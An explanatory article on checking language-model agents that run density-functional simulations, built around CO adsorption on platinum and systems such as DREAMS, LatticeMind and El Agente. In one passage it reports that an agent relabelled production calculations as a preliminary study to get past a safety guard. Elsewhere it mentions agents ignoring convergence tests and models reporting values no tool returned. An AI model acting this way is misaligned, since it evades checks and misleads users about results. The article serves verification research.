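# Checking language models that run scientific simulations: tying answers to what the tool returned

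## How a language model runs a simulation and reports the result

Chemists and materials scientists use simulation programs to compute properties that are slow or expensive to measure, such as how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal. These programs are hard to use because somebody has to choose a physical approximation, write an input file in a fixed format, judge whether the run ended properly and find the right number in a long output file. Many research groups have built systems in which a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, does this work. *Computational materials agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports a marked rise in such studies since 2023. The user of such a system asks a question in ordinary English and gets a few sentences in reply, usually including a number.

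The number a language model reports may be wrong for several largely unrelated reasons. The model may have run the wrong calculation, or the right one may have stopped before its result converged. The model may have misread the output or stated a value that no program returned. Every step may also have gone as intended, but with an inaccurate physical approximation. A reader who sees only the final sentence cannot tell these cases apart, so checking has to start with the steps that produced it.

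### Agents and tool calls

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, which the review calls the harness, to run a program. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in an agreed format. The tool call contains the name of a tool and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs. The harness recognises the request, runs the program and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The output, as recorded by the harness, is the tool result. A language model that works in such a loop, reading each result and deciding the next step, is an agent.

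*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system of the same name for materials simulation. One agent plans the study and assigns tasks, another sets up calculations and analyses their results, and a third submits jobs to a computer cluster. All three run on the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions and tools. One tool, "read_energy_from_output", takes a list of output files. The model writes the tool's name and the list, and ordinary code then opens the files, finds the energy in each and returns the values.

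*El Agente* (Zou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a system for quantum chemistry, divides the work more finely. Separate agents build the molecule's geometry, write the input file for the quantum-chemistry program ORCA, run the program and extract the results. Each agent passes only a short summary to the agent above it, so the one that writes the final answer may never have received the output file.

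The model generates its final answer as text, just as it generates a tool call. Nothing in that process forces a number in the answer to equal the number in the tool result. The model can copy the value, round it or write a different one, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

### What a density-functional code takes in and gives out

DREAMS runs its simulations with Quantum ESPRESSO, a package for density-functional theory (DFT). DFT is a quantum-mechanical method that computes the energy and structure of molecules and solids from their electron density, which describes how the electrons are spread out in space. Quantum ESPRESSO reads a plain text file and writes another.

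The input file describes an atomic structure by giving the elements, the position of each atom and the size of the box that holds the atoms. The program treats this box as repeating endlessly in all three directions, which suits a crystal. For a surface, the user builds a slab a few atomic layers thick and leaves a gap of vacuum above it so that the slab and its copies do not affect each other.

The file also specifies a functional, which is DFT's approximation for electron exchange and correlation (the part of the electrons' interaction that has no simple exact formula). Different functionals give different answers. The local density approximation (LDA) uses only the electron density at each point, while PBE (Perdew-Burke-Ernzerhof) also uses how steeply the density changes there. The file also gives a pseudopotential for each element, a stand-in for the nucleus and inner electrons, so the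 program computes only the outer electrons, which do the bonding.

Other numerical settings control how finely the program resolves the problem. The program builds the electrons' wavefunctions out of plane waves, and the energy cutoff sets the shortest wavelength it can use. In a repeating structure, electron states also differ in how much their phase shifts from one copy of the box to the next. The program cannot calculate every possible shift, so it samples a grid of them, called the k-point mesh. A higher cutoff and a denser mesh bring the result closer to what the functional would give at unlimited resolution, but they take more computer time.

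The next problem is circular, because the potential acting on each electron depends on where all the electrons are, which is what the program has to find. The program therefore starts from a guess at the electron density, works out the potential, solves for the wavefunctions in that potential and uses them to compute a new density. It blends the new density with the old and repeats these steps until the input and output densities agree within a set tolerance. The calculation has then reached self-consistency, and the program prints a total energy. A single-point calculation ends there. In a relaxation, the program also computes the force on each atom, moves the atoms a little and repeats the whole loop until the forces are close to zero.

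### The running case: carbon monoxide on platinum

Wang and colleagues tested DREAMS on the well-known problem of which site a carbon monoxide (CO) molecule prefers on the flat, densely packed platinum surface called Pt(111). The molecule can stand on top of one platinum atom, bridge two, or sit in a hollow between three. An fcc hollow (face-centred cubic, after platinum's crystal structure) has no atom directly beneath it in the second layer. The problem also has some practical importance because CO comes into contact with platinum in catalytic converters and fuel-cell electrodes, according to the University of Michigan's *DREAMS* page.

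For each site, the adsorption energy measures what the system gains when the molecule binds:

E_ads = E(slab with CO) − E(clean slab) − E(CO alone)

The more negative this value, the stronger the binding. DREAMS had to report the adsorption energy on top of an atom minus the adsorption energy in the fcc hollow. Both contain the same clean slab and the same lone molecule, so those terms drop out and two totals remain:

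ΔE = E(slab with CO on top) − E(slab with CO in the fcc hollow)

A positive ΔE means that the hollow has the lower energy, so the calculation predicts that CO binds more strongly there. The values below are in electronvolts (eV), the usual unit of energy at the atomic scale, and are for one CO molecule per four surface atoms. Wang and colleagues compared the DREAMS result with a human expert's result and with the range they found in earlier publications.

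| Functional | DREAMS | Human expert | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | 0.1078 eV | 0.108 eV | 0.10 to 0.24 eV |
| LDA | 0.318 eV | 0.320 eV | 0.32 to 0.45 eV |

Each of the two totals is enormous next to the difference between them, because it counts every outer electron in the box. Suppose, for the sake of round figures, that the total with CO in the hollow is −20,000.0000 eV. The total with CO on top is then −19,999.8922 eV, and the whole answer amounts to about five millionths of either number. Now let a coarse energy cutoff put both totals 2 eV too high. The difference is still 0.1078 eV, since the same error stands on both sides. But if somebody raises the cutoff for only one of the two, most of that 2 eV lands in the answer, which comes out nearly twenty times too large or with the wrong sign. (In a real calculation the errors on the two sides are never exactly equal. That is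 why the settings have to be fine enough as well as identical.)

DREAMS therefore requires all calculations in a comparison to use the same cutoff, k-point spacing, pseudopotentials and other physical settings. Wang and colleagues make an exception only for settings that affect how the self-consistency loop converges, such as how much of the new density to mix in at each iteration. These may differ as long as the difference doesn't change the converged energy.

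### From the request to the sentence

The request to DREAMS specified the surface, the two sites and the coverage, but not the functional, the slab thickness or which energy to subtract from which. *Computational materials agents* lists what such requests may leave open, including the source of the structure, the level of approximation, the reference state and the acceptable error. The agent fills these gaps from templates, defaults or its own choices, so a careful calculation can answer a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind.

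The agent next writes the specification, the full list of calculations and settings. The planning agent in DREAMS first drew up 22 steps, from tests of the numerical settings to eight production calculations: six for the molecule in three orientations at each of the two sites, one for the clean slab and one for the lone molecule. An agent can choose the wrong kind of calculation at this stage. Wang and colleagues gave the same question and simulation tools to ChemGraph, another agent system, and several of its runs used single-point calculations where the atoms should have been free to relax. This is a silent error, because such a run finishes normally and prints a plausible energy.

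The specification then has to become an input file. In DREAMS, the model passes the settings as arguments to a tool, and ordinary code writes the file. Later files inherit their settings from the first. People work in much the same way. Environ's *QE PW Input File*, a guide to these files, notes that newcomers often find it easier to copy a working file and edit it. Inheritance keeps the calculations consistent, as the comparison requires, but it also copies a bad setting into every file in the set. The structure can also go wrong at this stage. MDCrow, a single-agent system in the same comparison, sometimes placed the CO molecule incorrectly on an otherwise valid surface.

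The run may fail openly. In a test described on the University of Michigan page, seven of the eight production jobs failed, and an earlier version of DREAMS had to diagnose and resubmit them. A run that reaches its limit on the number of rounds before it is self-consistent is easier to miss than an open failure, because the output file still contains energies from the completed rounds.

After the run, the agent has to find the right file and the right number in it. ChemGraph's agents gave different files the same name and overwrote some of them. A single file may also contain many candidates, since a relaxation prints a total energy each time the atoms have moved and only the last belongs to the final structure. The agent can also misread the units. Quantum ESPRESSO's *INPUT PW*, the official description for the package's main program, lists Rydberg atomic units as the default, while *INPUT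 CP*, for another program in the package, lists Hartree atomic units. One hartree is two rydbergs, so an agent that took the platinum totals for hartrees would double the difference and report 0.2156 eV. That value lies inside the literature range for PBE, so comparing it with published values would not reveal the mistake.

The arithmetic is short but can still go wrong. In one run of DREAMS without its checks, the agent compared raw total energies of slabs with different numbers of atoms to choose a slab thickness. This comparison gives almost no information about the surface, because every added atom changes the total by far more than the effect in question. Sign errors are also easy to make, even for people. Wang and colleagues define ΔE as on top minus hollow, yet for a third functional, BEEF-vdW, they report averages of −0.12 eV for DREAMS and −0.13 eV for the expert and conclude that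 the hollow is favoured. With that definition, a favoured hollow should give positive values.

Last, the model writes its answer. It may state a value that no tool returned, which is fabrication. Perhaps more often, it reports a result that a tool did return but omits the conditions. For example, a calculation may show that "with PBE, at one molecule to four surface atoms, the hollow is lower by 0.1078 eV". That result does not establish the broader claim that "CO prefers the fcc hollow on platinum".

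### What "trust the tool over the model" settles

Trusting the tool over the model is a good rule, but it doesn't separate three questions that need different evidence.

The record always settles what the tool returned. If the record contains 0.1078 eV and the model reports 0.18 eV, the model's report is wrong, whatever reasons it gives. Anyone with access to the record can see this without knowing chemistry. A claim that follows from a recorded tool result is grounded, though it can still be false.

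In the running case, the tool result is right if 0.1078 eV is what PBE gives for this surface with a correct setup and fine enough settings. The record shows what went into the program and what came out, but someone still has to judge whether the input was sensible and the run complete. The expert's 0.108 eV is weaker evidence than it looks, because DREAMS also came within 0.2% of that value with its checks switched off, when only 81% of the 26 essential steps had succeeded. Its tests of slab thickness and vacuum gap had not converged, and the errors happened to partly cancel. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the checks establish physical correctness, even for the full system, which traces each reported value back to the call that produced it.

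Neither the record nor a flawless setup can show whether the method is right about the real world, and in this case there is reason to doubt that it is. *The CO/Pt(111) Puzzle* (Feibelman, Hammer and colleagues, 2001) reports that well-converged DFT calculations favour the hollow site, whereas many low-temperature experiments find CO on top. A language model trained on this literature may well predict that CO sits on top, which would agree with the experiments on real platinum. But if it wrote that the PBE calculation had found the on-top site, it would still be misreporting the calculation.

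## Checking that the right calculation was set up

A language model can correctly read and report a converged energy that came from a different calculation than the one the user wanted. Checking the setup comes first because all the other checks depend on it. It also takes the least work, since it needs no new simulation and often little more chemistry than counting atoms.

### Reading the input file that ran

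The checker should work from the input file, because the agent's summary was written by the same model that is being checked. It also needs the version of the file that produced the reported result. *El Agente Sólido* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for simulating solids with Quantum ESPRESSO in which one agent edits the inputs of a failed calculation and resubmits it. A summary written before such an edit describes the failed run. Quantum ESPRESSO prints its main settings near the top of each output file, so the checker can confirm that an input and an output belong to the same run.

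The next step is to derive the basic facts of the calculation from the file and compare each with the request. In the running case, suppose the slab is four layers thick. With one CO molecule for every four surface atoms, the box should contain 16 platinum atoms, four in each layer, plus one carbon and one oxygen. Lengths are in ångströms (Å), the usual unit for distances between atoms.

| Property | Where to find it | What the platinum case requires |
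|---|---|---|
| Formula and atom count | The list of atomic positions | Pt₁₆CO, 18 atoms |
| Charge | "tot_charge" (zero if absent) | Neutral |
| Spin | "nspin" and the starting magnetisation | No net spin |
| Cell | The cell vectors | Two edges of about 5.6 Å at 60° or 120°, and a third long enough for the slab and the vacuum |
| Functional | The pseudopotential files, unless "input_dft" overrides them | The one named in the answer |
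| Task type | "calculation" | "relax" |

The functional and the task type are easy to get wrong. The functional often doesn't appear in the input file because Quantum ESPRESSO reads it from the pseudopotential files. An agent that reuses LDA pseudopotentials from an old project will run an LDA calculation even if it planned to use a different functional. If the line for the task type is missing, the program runs a single-point calculation. This silent error occurred in several of ChemGraph's runs.

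The output file also lists the number of electrons, which provides a second check on the formula and the charge. With the usual pseudopotentials, carbon contributes four outer electrons and oxygen six, so the run with CO on the slab must have ten more electrons than the run with the clean slab. If it doesn't, the two runs differ in their slab, platinum pseudopotential or charge.

Both adsorption sites give the formula Pt₁₆CO, so counting atoms can't distinguish them. At the top site, the carbon atom is directly above a platinum atom in the top layer. At the fcc hollow site, it is above the centre of a triangle of top-layer atoms, with no second-layer atom directly below. A few lines of code can check this, and should check both the starting and final structures, because the molecule can slide from one site to the other during relaxation. If it did, both total energies would describe the same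 structure, and ΔE would be near zero.

El Agente Quntur, a newer quantum-chemistry system from the group behind El Agente, made this kind of mistake. It treated two relaxed structures as different molecules, methyl isocyanide and a carbene, when they were the same structure (Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues, *El Agente Quntur*, 2026). The system had labeled each structure as the intended molecule.

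When a request leaves a property open, as the platinum request did with the functional and the slab thickness, the checker can only compare that property with what the answer claims. Kumar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they graded their own system, partly on its input files, with rubrics that computational chemists had designed. Some rubric items follow from the question. For iron, the input has to set a starting magnetisation, because a run without one can settle into a non-magnetic state and still finish normally.

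In another exercise, the agent has to find the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists compression, from the energies of 15 structures with volumes from 7% below normal to 7% above. The rubric requires the task type "relax" and rules out "vc-relax", which also lets the box change size. With "vc-relax", all 15 structures would move back towards the same volume, leaving no energy-volume curve to fit.

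Other items in the same rubrics are the group's own standards, such as an energy cutoff of at least 90 rydbergs and a particular correction for the weak long-range attraction between atoms. Leaving out that correction gives a different calculation, but the request doesn't rule it out. A checker should list such settings as the agent's choices and let the user accept or reject them.

### Settings and files that calculations share

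Most answers depend on more than one input file. The user in the platinum case asked for the most favourable orientation of the molecule at each site, so an answer from one orientation per site would be incomplete even if both inputs were flawless. The checker should therefore list the calculations the request requires before opening the directory, because reviewing the existing files will not reveal a missing calculation. Wang and colleagues report that DREAMS detected partway through its run that the inputs for the clean slab and the lone molecule were missing, and then generated them.

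Once the list is complete, the checker can compare linked inputs in an ordinary file-comparison program. The inputs for the two sites should differ in their atomic positions and output directory names, but in nothing else that affects the energy. In a convergence test, only the setting under test should change. Kumar and colleagues award points for this in a series of 11 runs on iron, where only the cutoffs may change.

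Linked calculations tend to end up with different settings when somebody repairs a failed run. During the platinum study, the DREAMS agent that diagnoses failures proposed reducing the share of new density mixed in at each round from 0.7 to 0.3 and allowing 300 rounds instead of 200. These changes fall under DREAMS's exception for settings of the self-consistency loop, so they can be limited to the run that needed them. The agent also proposed a higher energy cutoff and a wider smearing, a slight artificial blurring of the boundary between filled and empty electron states that helps calculations on metals converge. Both changes shift the total energy, so they have to go into every linked input. When DREAMS later replaced its provisional cutoff of 80 rydbergs with 95, it reran every calculation that entered the final energy difference.

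Matching settings still don't make a fair comparison if the calculations start from an unsuitable file. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues give an example from El Agente Quntur, which compared two functionals, B3LYP and ωB97X-D3, on a magnetic property of a phosphorus compound. Both runs used one geometry, which the agent had relaxed with ωB97X-D3. Any difference between the two results therefore mixes the effect of the functional with the effect of a geometry that belongs to only one of them. (Chemists sometimes fix the geometry on purpose, to isolate the functional's effect on the property. The report then has to say so.)

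Some calculations also depend on files written by earlier ones. To obtain a density of states, which counts how many electron states lie at each energy, a user commonly runs a self-consistent calculation, saves the electron density and starts a second run that reads it. If the second run reads a density saved from an earlier version of the structure, it can still finish normally but give a wrong result. For each file that a run reads from an earlier one, the checker should confirm that the file exists, that it came from this study and this structure, and that the run that wrote it had finished.

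### Set-up errors in comparisons between agents

Two comparisons show how often agents make these mistakes when there is little to prevent them. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues gave 17 quantum-chemistry tasks to El Agente Quntur and to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and repeated each task five times. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. Claude Code could search the web and had basic instructions for preparing and running ORCA files, but no further guidance on chemistry. Expert graders gave Quntur an average of 90.5 points out of 100 and Claude Code 61.7.

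The recurring errors the paper describes are Claude Code's, and many concern the structure being simulated. One task on excited states needed a molecule relaxed in its ground state. In one run, Claude Code relaxed it in an excited state instead. In the other four runs, it used a structure it had written by hand or taken from a force field, a classical approximation that takes little compute, and neither relaxed it with DFT nor ran a frequency calculation.

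A frequency calculation finds how the atoms vibrate around their positions. At a stable structure, all the frequencies are real numbers. An imaginary frequency means that the energy falls when the atoms move along that vibration, so the structure is not a minimum. A relaxation can end on a saddle point with forces close to zero and look finished, and this check reveals the error. In a task on formaldehyde, whose lowest excited state is bent into a shallow pyramid, all five of Claude Code's runs kept the flat shape and skipped the frequency calculation that would have exposed the problem.

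Some runs computed the wrong quantity. The formaldehyde task asked for a fluorescence rate that depends on the molecule's vibrations, but all five runs calculated standard electronic transitions. In a task on nuclear magnetic resonance, four of the five runs lacked one or both of the reference calculations needed to turn a computed response into a chemical shift, which is defined relative to a reference compound. The input files were often technically valid. Comparing each one with the request would have caught the excited-state relaxation, but only a list of required calculations would have revealed the missing frequency and reference calculations.

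The gap in scores should be read with some caution, because members of the team that built Quntur also designed the benchmark and graded the runs, and the scores cover planning and analysis as well as set-up. Quntur made errors too. The failures that recurred in all five runs are better evidence than the averages, because they are hard to attribute to chance and Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues have published the files.

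In the other comparison, Wang and colleagues gave ChemGraph and MDCrow the same DFT tools as DREAMS and changed their prompts only enough to suit the subject. On a short task, calculating the lattice constant of lithium, all three systems completed every step and came within 0.55% of the reference. On the running case, the platinum problem, MDCrow attempted 48% of the steps, succeeded in 29% and produced no final value. ChemGraph attempted 90% and succeeded in 57%, and its answer was off by 389% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.390 eV between runs. DREAMS completed every step with an error of 0.2%.

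An error of 389% on an expert value of 0.108 eV is about 0.42 eV. Wang and colleagues attribute it to repeated calculations and overwritten intermediate files, though the single-point runs probably also contributed. An overwritten file can cause an error this large because the answer is a small difference between two very large energies. If the hollow run overwrites the output of the on-top run, the agent reads the same energy twice and finds no preference between the two sites. If the leftover file comes from an earlier test with a coarser cutoff, the error can reach electronvolts.

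The developers of DREAMS made this comparison, and they did not give ChemGraph the canvas, the shared memory that the DREAMS tools normally read from and write to. The canvas requires confirmation before overwriting an existing entry. ChemGraph therefore lacked a safeguard against the error it made, and the result is better evidence for protected storage than for one agent design over another. The comparison also used a version of DREAMS that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. A simple remedy is to give every run its own directory, refuse to overwrite files, and store a fingerprint of each input file (a short code computed from its contents) next to the result.

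### Checking before the solver starts

All the errors above left traces in the project files, and software could have found many of them before any heavy computation began. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea, which works mainly with the DFT program RESCU. The team has close ties to RESCU. Four of the six members work at the Montréal company Nanoacademic Technologies, and a fifth, Hong Guo of McGill University, co-wrote the paper that introduced the program.

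LatticeMind first searches the solver's documentation and any files the user supplied. A supervising agent then turns the request into a workflow contract, a structured list of the stages in the calculation, the files each stage must read and write, and the checks that must pass before it may run. For a density of states, the contract requires a finished self-consistent run with a saved density and a second input whose "rho.in" entry points to that density. The second stage may not start until that path exists. A contract for the platinum case might list six relaxations with CO, which share the same physical settings but have separate output directories, and a final subtraction that uses the lowest energy from each site.

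Other agents then choose the settings, build the atomic structure and write the input files. Ordinary code checks that the solver accepts every keyword, each value has the right type, the entries required for the task are present and the pseudopotential paths are valid. It also compares the links between stages with the contract and applies simple geometric limits to the structure. If a project varies a setting over several runs, each run must write to a different place. If the user wants a property of particular atoms or orbitals, the input must name them.

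When a check fails, LatticeMind sends the specific error back to the step that wrote the faulty file, and that step tries again. The benchmark allowed at most three repairs. If the files still fail, the system stops without starting the solver. If they pass, either the user or a policy set in advance can approve the run.

Vegh and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 44 requests with three of the cheaper commercial models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A script outside the system compared the results with values from the literature or from the Materials Project, a public database. All 132 runs passed, 119 of them on the first validated plan and 13 after one repair. Vegh and colleagues then removed parts of the system in turn to find out which mattered, running 23 of the harder requests three times each with GPT-5.4-mini.

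| Version | Runs that passed, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 69 |
| Without the workflow contract | 60 |
| Without the solver's documentation | 58 |
| Without repair after a failed check | 55 |
| Repair only after a failed solver run | 49 |
| Without the checks before the run | 40 |
| Model with documentation only | 1 |
| Model alone | 0 |

Removing the checks did the most harm, partly because the system needs their error messages to attempt a repair. The version that waited for the solver to fail, which represents the usual design of such agents, reached 71%. It attempted a repair in 14 runs and succeeded in only five. It also used about 102,000 tokens per success, compared with 49,000 for the full system.

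Most of the failures behind that 71% pass rate were visible to anyone who looked, because the runs never completed. Vegh and colleagues count about 53 of the 69 runs in that group as completed, and 49 of those passed. The other four or so, about one in thirteen completed runs, failed the checks and are more dangerous, because a user would have received them as ordinary results.

Another reason the models alone failed almost every time is that they had probably seen little RESCU input in training. With VASP, a much more widely used DFT program, GPT-5.4-mini alone wrote inputs that ran in 7 of 19 cases, while LatticeMind passed all 19. In 13 of the cases, one stage had to reuse the density from another, and GPT-5.4-mini alone never made that link. A few of its inputs for those cases ran anyway because they recomputed each stage from the start, which wastes time but doesn't necessarily make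 the answer wrong.

Vegh and colleagues ran each of the 44 requests only once per model, so a model's perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 92%. The scores are also limited because the requests were derived from RESCU tutorials and documentation, although Vegh and colleagues changed every one.

A deeper limit is that the supervising agent, itself a language model, writes the contract and may misread the request. The other agents can then produce files that satisfy the contract but set up the wrong calculation. The benchmark had an external scorer with its own specification for every case, but a user with a new question has no such scorer. So somebody should compare the contract with the original request before the run. This is a fairly small job because the contract is much shorter than the files it covers.

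### When the request is to repeat a published calculation

When the request is to reproduce a result from a paper, the input has to match the paper's methods section. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, Sharma (2026) examined how often that is possible for a group of pentagonal two-dimensional materials, which are sheets of atoms arranged in five-sided rings. A small open model, Qwen3 with four billion parameters, ran on a laptop's graphics processor and read each paper for its settings. The pipeline accepted a setting only if the model quoted a passage for it and ordinary code found that passage in the paper.

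A paper counted as complete only if it reported the DFT program, the functional, the pseudopotential, the k-point mesh, the vacuum gap, the energy and force tolerances, and the cutoff or basis settings that the program needs. Only 19 of 57 papers, a third, passed.

The true share of complete papers may well be higher. When an expert labelled 25 of the papers by hand, the labels showed that the model had found 67.3% of the settings that were present, and that only 36.5% of the settings it marked as missing were really missing. The pipeline also ignored supplementary files, where journals often put such details, which may explain why 10 of 17 preprints counted as complete but only 9 of 40 journal articles did. The count of complete papers is the most volatile figure in the study, because a single misread setting can change whether a paper counts as complete. The expert and the pipeline disagreed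 about five of the 25 papers, but the errors went both ways, so their totals differed by only one.

Even a complete methods section usually omits the relaxed coordinates of the atoms. Sharma therefore started the recalculations from idealised versions of each structure and ran them in SIESTA, another DFT program. Ordinary code decided when a run had converged and aligned the axes before comparing the cells. Six of the eight lattice constants came within 2% of the published values, but one material was off by about 6.9%. Sharma excluded some structures from the comparison because they relaxed out of their starting pattern. An agent's report of repeating a published calculation should therefore list every setting and structure the agent had to supply.

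One error in the study shows why the input file has to be compared with the original source. A paper reported a lattice constant for a sheet of silicon disulfide, SiS₂. The pipeline stored the value under silicon alone and set up a calculation for the pure element. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the quotation test. Comparing the input file with the pipeline's own record would also have missed the error, because both listed silicon. Sharma found the mistake by reading the case. Comparing the formula in the input with the formula in the paper would have revealed it.

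### When a gate changes a setting

LatticeMind stops if its checks keep failing, whereas Sharma's pipeline often substitutes its own value and continues. Its 13 gates, which are pieces of ordinary code, check the model's proposed settings before they reach SIESTA. For a flat sheet, one gate forces the k-point mesh to a single point in the direction across the vacuum. Another resets the cutoff for SIESTA's real-space grid to 350 rydbergs if the proposed value is below 50 or above 2,000. The gates intervened on all 17 of the model's proposals because it wrote settings in the notation of the literature, such as "GGA/PBE", and the program required a stricter format.

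There are good reasons for this design. A small model may not manage a repair, and code makes the same correction every time. Refusals can also lead an agent to look for a way round. When the safety guard in DREAMS rejected a script labelled as production work because its cutoff had no proper source, the agent relabelled the calculations as a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues report, and the guard let them through. (Another check later issued a warning about the cutoff.)

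But a gate that substitutes a setting can change the calculation the user asked for. Suppose a user wants the site preference of CO on platinum with LDA, but a gate finds the entry malformed and falls back on PBE. The run finishes, and the agent reports 0.1078 eV. The LDA answer is 0.318 eV, about three times as large. The reported number would be grounded in the tool's output, and the calculation could be flawless, but the result would be for PBE instead of the LDA the user requested.

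How serious this is depends on the setting. Rewriting "GGA/PBE" in the program's own notation does not change the calculation. A single k-point across the vacuum is the standard choice for an isolated sheet, so it carries little risk. A reset cutoff changes the resolution, and a convergence test can show whether that affects the result. Changing the functional, formula, charge, spin state or task type produces a different calculation from the one the user requested, and testing numerical settings cannot correct that. Sharma's gates treat some of these cases separately. For example, if a paper used a hybrid functional, which SIESTA cannot reproduce, the pipeline records a departure from the published method.

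Logging partly addresses the objection. For each call, Sharma's pipeline records what the model proposed, what the code applied and which gate made any change, so readers of the log can find every substitution. The pipeline also leaves values extracted from a paper unaltered, even when they fall outside the expected range, because an unusual value may be what the paper actually used. However, the model's proposal can differ from the user's request. If the user asks for LDA and the model proposes a well-formed PBE input, no gate fires and the log shows nothing unusual. The log therefore needs to include the requested value as well.

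When gates fire on every call, the log fills with harmless corrections, and a reader can easily overlook an important one, such as a changed functional. It is safer to let the code correct notation and numerical settings and log each correction, but require approval before it changes any property that defines the calculation. The code must also apply each numerical correction to every linked input.

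## Checking that the calculation converged

A correct input file can still produce an unfinished result, so the next step is to check whether the run converged. Computational chemists use "converged" to mean four different things, and the checker has to check all four because a run can pass on one and fail on another. An agent that writes "the calculation converged" may mean only that the program printed a message about self-consistency.

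| What has to converge | What to look for | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency loop | The program's message that the loop met its tolerance at the final geometry | Whether the electrons reached the state of lowest energy, or even a stable one |
| Relaxation | Forces below the tolerance before the run hit its step limit | Whether the structure is a minimum, and still the intended one |
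| Numerical settings | The reported quantity at two or more successively finer settings | The settings that nobody varied, and the accuracy of the functional |
| Intended state or structure | Magnetic moment and orbitals for the electrons; imaginary frequencies and bonding for the atoms | Whether a lower state exists that the calculation never approached |

### Messages at the end of a run

Quantum ESPRESSO ends each self-consistency loop with a line that either gives the number of iterations the loop took to converge or reports that convergence failed. The program prints "JOB DONE" at the end of the file in both cases, so a script that searches only for that phrase will accept a loop that did not converge. In a relaxation, only the last loop's message matters.

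Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a similar case in a later study, in which El Agente Quntur calculated excited states. A job on benzene ended normally even though its orbital gradient, a measure of how far the orbitals are from settling, was still above the program's threshold. The agent noticed this and restarted the job, which then converged. A follow-up job that read the saved orbitals gave a different energy from the one just calculated, so the agent discarded that result too and ran both stages in a single job.

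For a relaxation, the checker needs the largest remaining force and the tolerance. In Sharma's pipeline for pentagonal sheets, the target is forces below 0.02 eV per ångström. A relaxation that runs out of steps before converging still leaves a final structure and an energy in the file, and both look like ordinary results.

Forces can be small at a saddle point, or after the atoms have left the structure the user asked about. In Sharma's study, a sheet with the formula BN₂ started from a cell with two equal sides and relaxed until one was 5.8% longer than the other. In a carbon sheet, the difference reached 18.6%. The pipeline marked both results as inconclusive and withheld the comparison with published values. A language model chose which of eight checks to run, and ordinary code ran them. On one occasion the model chose none, and the code ran all eight.

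### A stopping rule outside the agent's control

An agent tests the numerical settings by repeating the calculation with finer ones until the result stops changing. There is good reason not to let the agent decide when that has happened. Wang and colleagues saw agents disregard convergence test results during long development runs of DREAMS.

In Sharma's pipeline, ordinary code makes the decision. After each relaxation it compares the new result with the previous one and accepts the pair only if both of these conditions hold:

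|Eᵢ − Eᵢ₋₁| / N ≤ 5 meV and |aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁| / aᵢ₋₁ ≤ 0.5%

Here E is the total energy, N the number of atoms in the cell and a the lattice constant. One meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. If either condition fails, the agent picks the next move from a fixed list: a finer real-space grid, a larger basis set (the functions from which SIESTA builds its orbitals), a denser k-point mesh, or stopping. The code rejects any proposal that would reduce the amount of computation, and it allows at most six rounds and four hours per material. The code applies the rule before it consults the agent, so a mistake by the agent can end the loop early but cannot get an unconverged calculation marked as converged.

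The calculations typically needed two to four steps and never reached the limits. But the agent chose the finer grid in all 24 of its calls, so it never tested a larger basis set or a denser k-point mesh, and the runs still passed the rule. The recomputed lattice constants were too large by 0.090 Å on average. Sharma attributes this to the basis set, which the loop could have enlarged. A report of convergence should therefore list the settings that the test varied.

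### Testing the quantity in the answer

Sharma's rule suits its purpose because it includes the lattice constant, which is the quantity the study reports. The energy condition alone would be a poor guide to which site CO prefers on platinum, because that preference depends on a small difference between two large total energies.

Many DFT studies use a stricter threshold of 1 meV per atom. The platinum cell with CO contains 18 atoms, so under this threshold each total energy can change by up to 18 meV between one setting and the next. If one total changes by 18 meV and the other doesn't change, ΔE shifts by 18 meV, a sixth of the 108 meV that DREAMS reported with PBE. If both change by 18 meV in opposite directions, ΔE shifts by 36 meV, a third of the reported value. A threshold of 5 meV per atom would allow a single total to change by up to 90 meV.

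Most of the error usually cancels between the two sites, but the per-atom test doesn't show how much. Suppose a higher cutoff lowers the on-top total by 16 meV and the hollow total by 2 meV. Both changes are below 1 meV per atom, but ΔE falls by 14 meV, or 13%. If the totals instead drop by 90 and 89 meV, both changes fail the per-atom test by a wide margin, but ΔE changes by only 1 meV and is probably good enough.

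The agent should therefore test whether ΔE itself has converged, by calculating both sites at each setting and checking how much the difference changes. This doubles the number of runs in the test, but it checks the quantity the user asked about. The agent should test the k-point mesh, slab thickness and vacuum gap the same way.

How tightly a calculation must be converged should depend on the claim it supports. To show that PBE favours the hollow site, the agent only needs to know the 108 meV difference to within 20 or 30 meV. To report "0.1078 eV", it would need numerical errors of about 0.1 meV. Wang and colleagues built a version of this idea into DREAMS, whose judge models treat a coarse setting differently in an exploratory run than in a calculation that supports a final claim.

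### Runs that only appear self-consistent

All these comparisons assume that each total energy belongs to the state the program should have found. This can be false even when the program reports convergence, as Sotoudeh (2026) shows in *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations*, using a simple test and a large set of recalculated materials.

Some states above the lowest energy also have an electron density that reproduces itself in the loop. Some of these states are unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge. The loop can converge to one of them even though a small change to the state would lower the energy.

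Sotoudeh's test, the descent probe, supplies the push. It restarts the calculation from the final orbitals and switches to direct minimisation, which adjusts the orbitals to lower the energy instead of blending old and new densities. In VASP, the user selects this method with the setting "ALGO=All", and the program itself needs no modification. The probe then computes

ΔA = A(end of the restart) − A(orbitals that the run returned)

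where A is the free energy of the electrons, meaning the total energy with a small correction for the smearing. The run fails if A drops by more than 10δ, where δ is the energy tolerance that the run claimed to have met. The factor of ten allows for slow convergence. If each energy change is at most 0.9 times the one before, a last change of δ leaves at most δ × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9δ still to come.

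A drop in free energy during a restart with the same functional and settings is strong evidence that the returned state was not the lowest one, because any permissible set of orbitals gives a free energy at or above the minimum. The starting value has to come from the first step of the restart, since the energy a code reports while it blends densities can lie below the true minimum.

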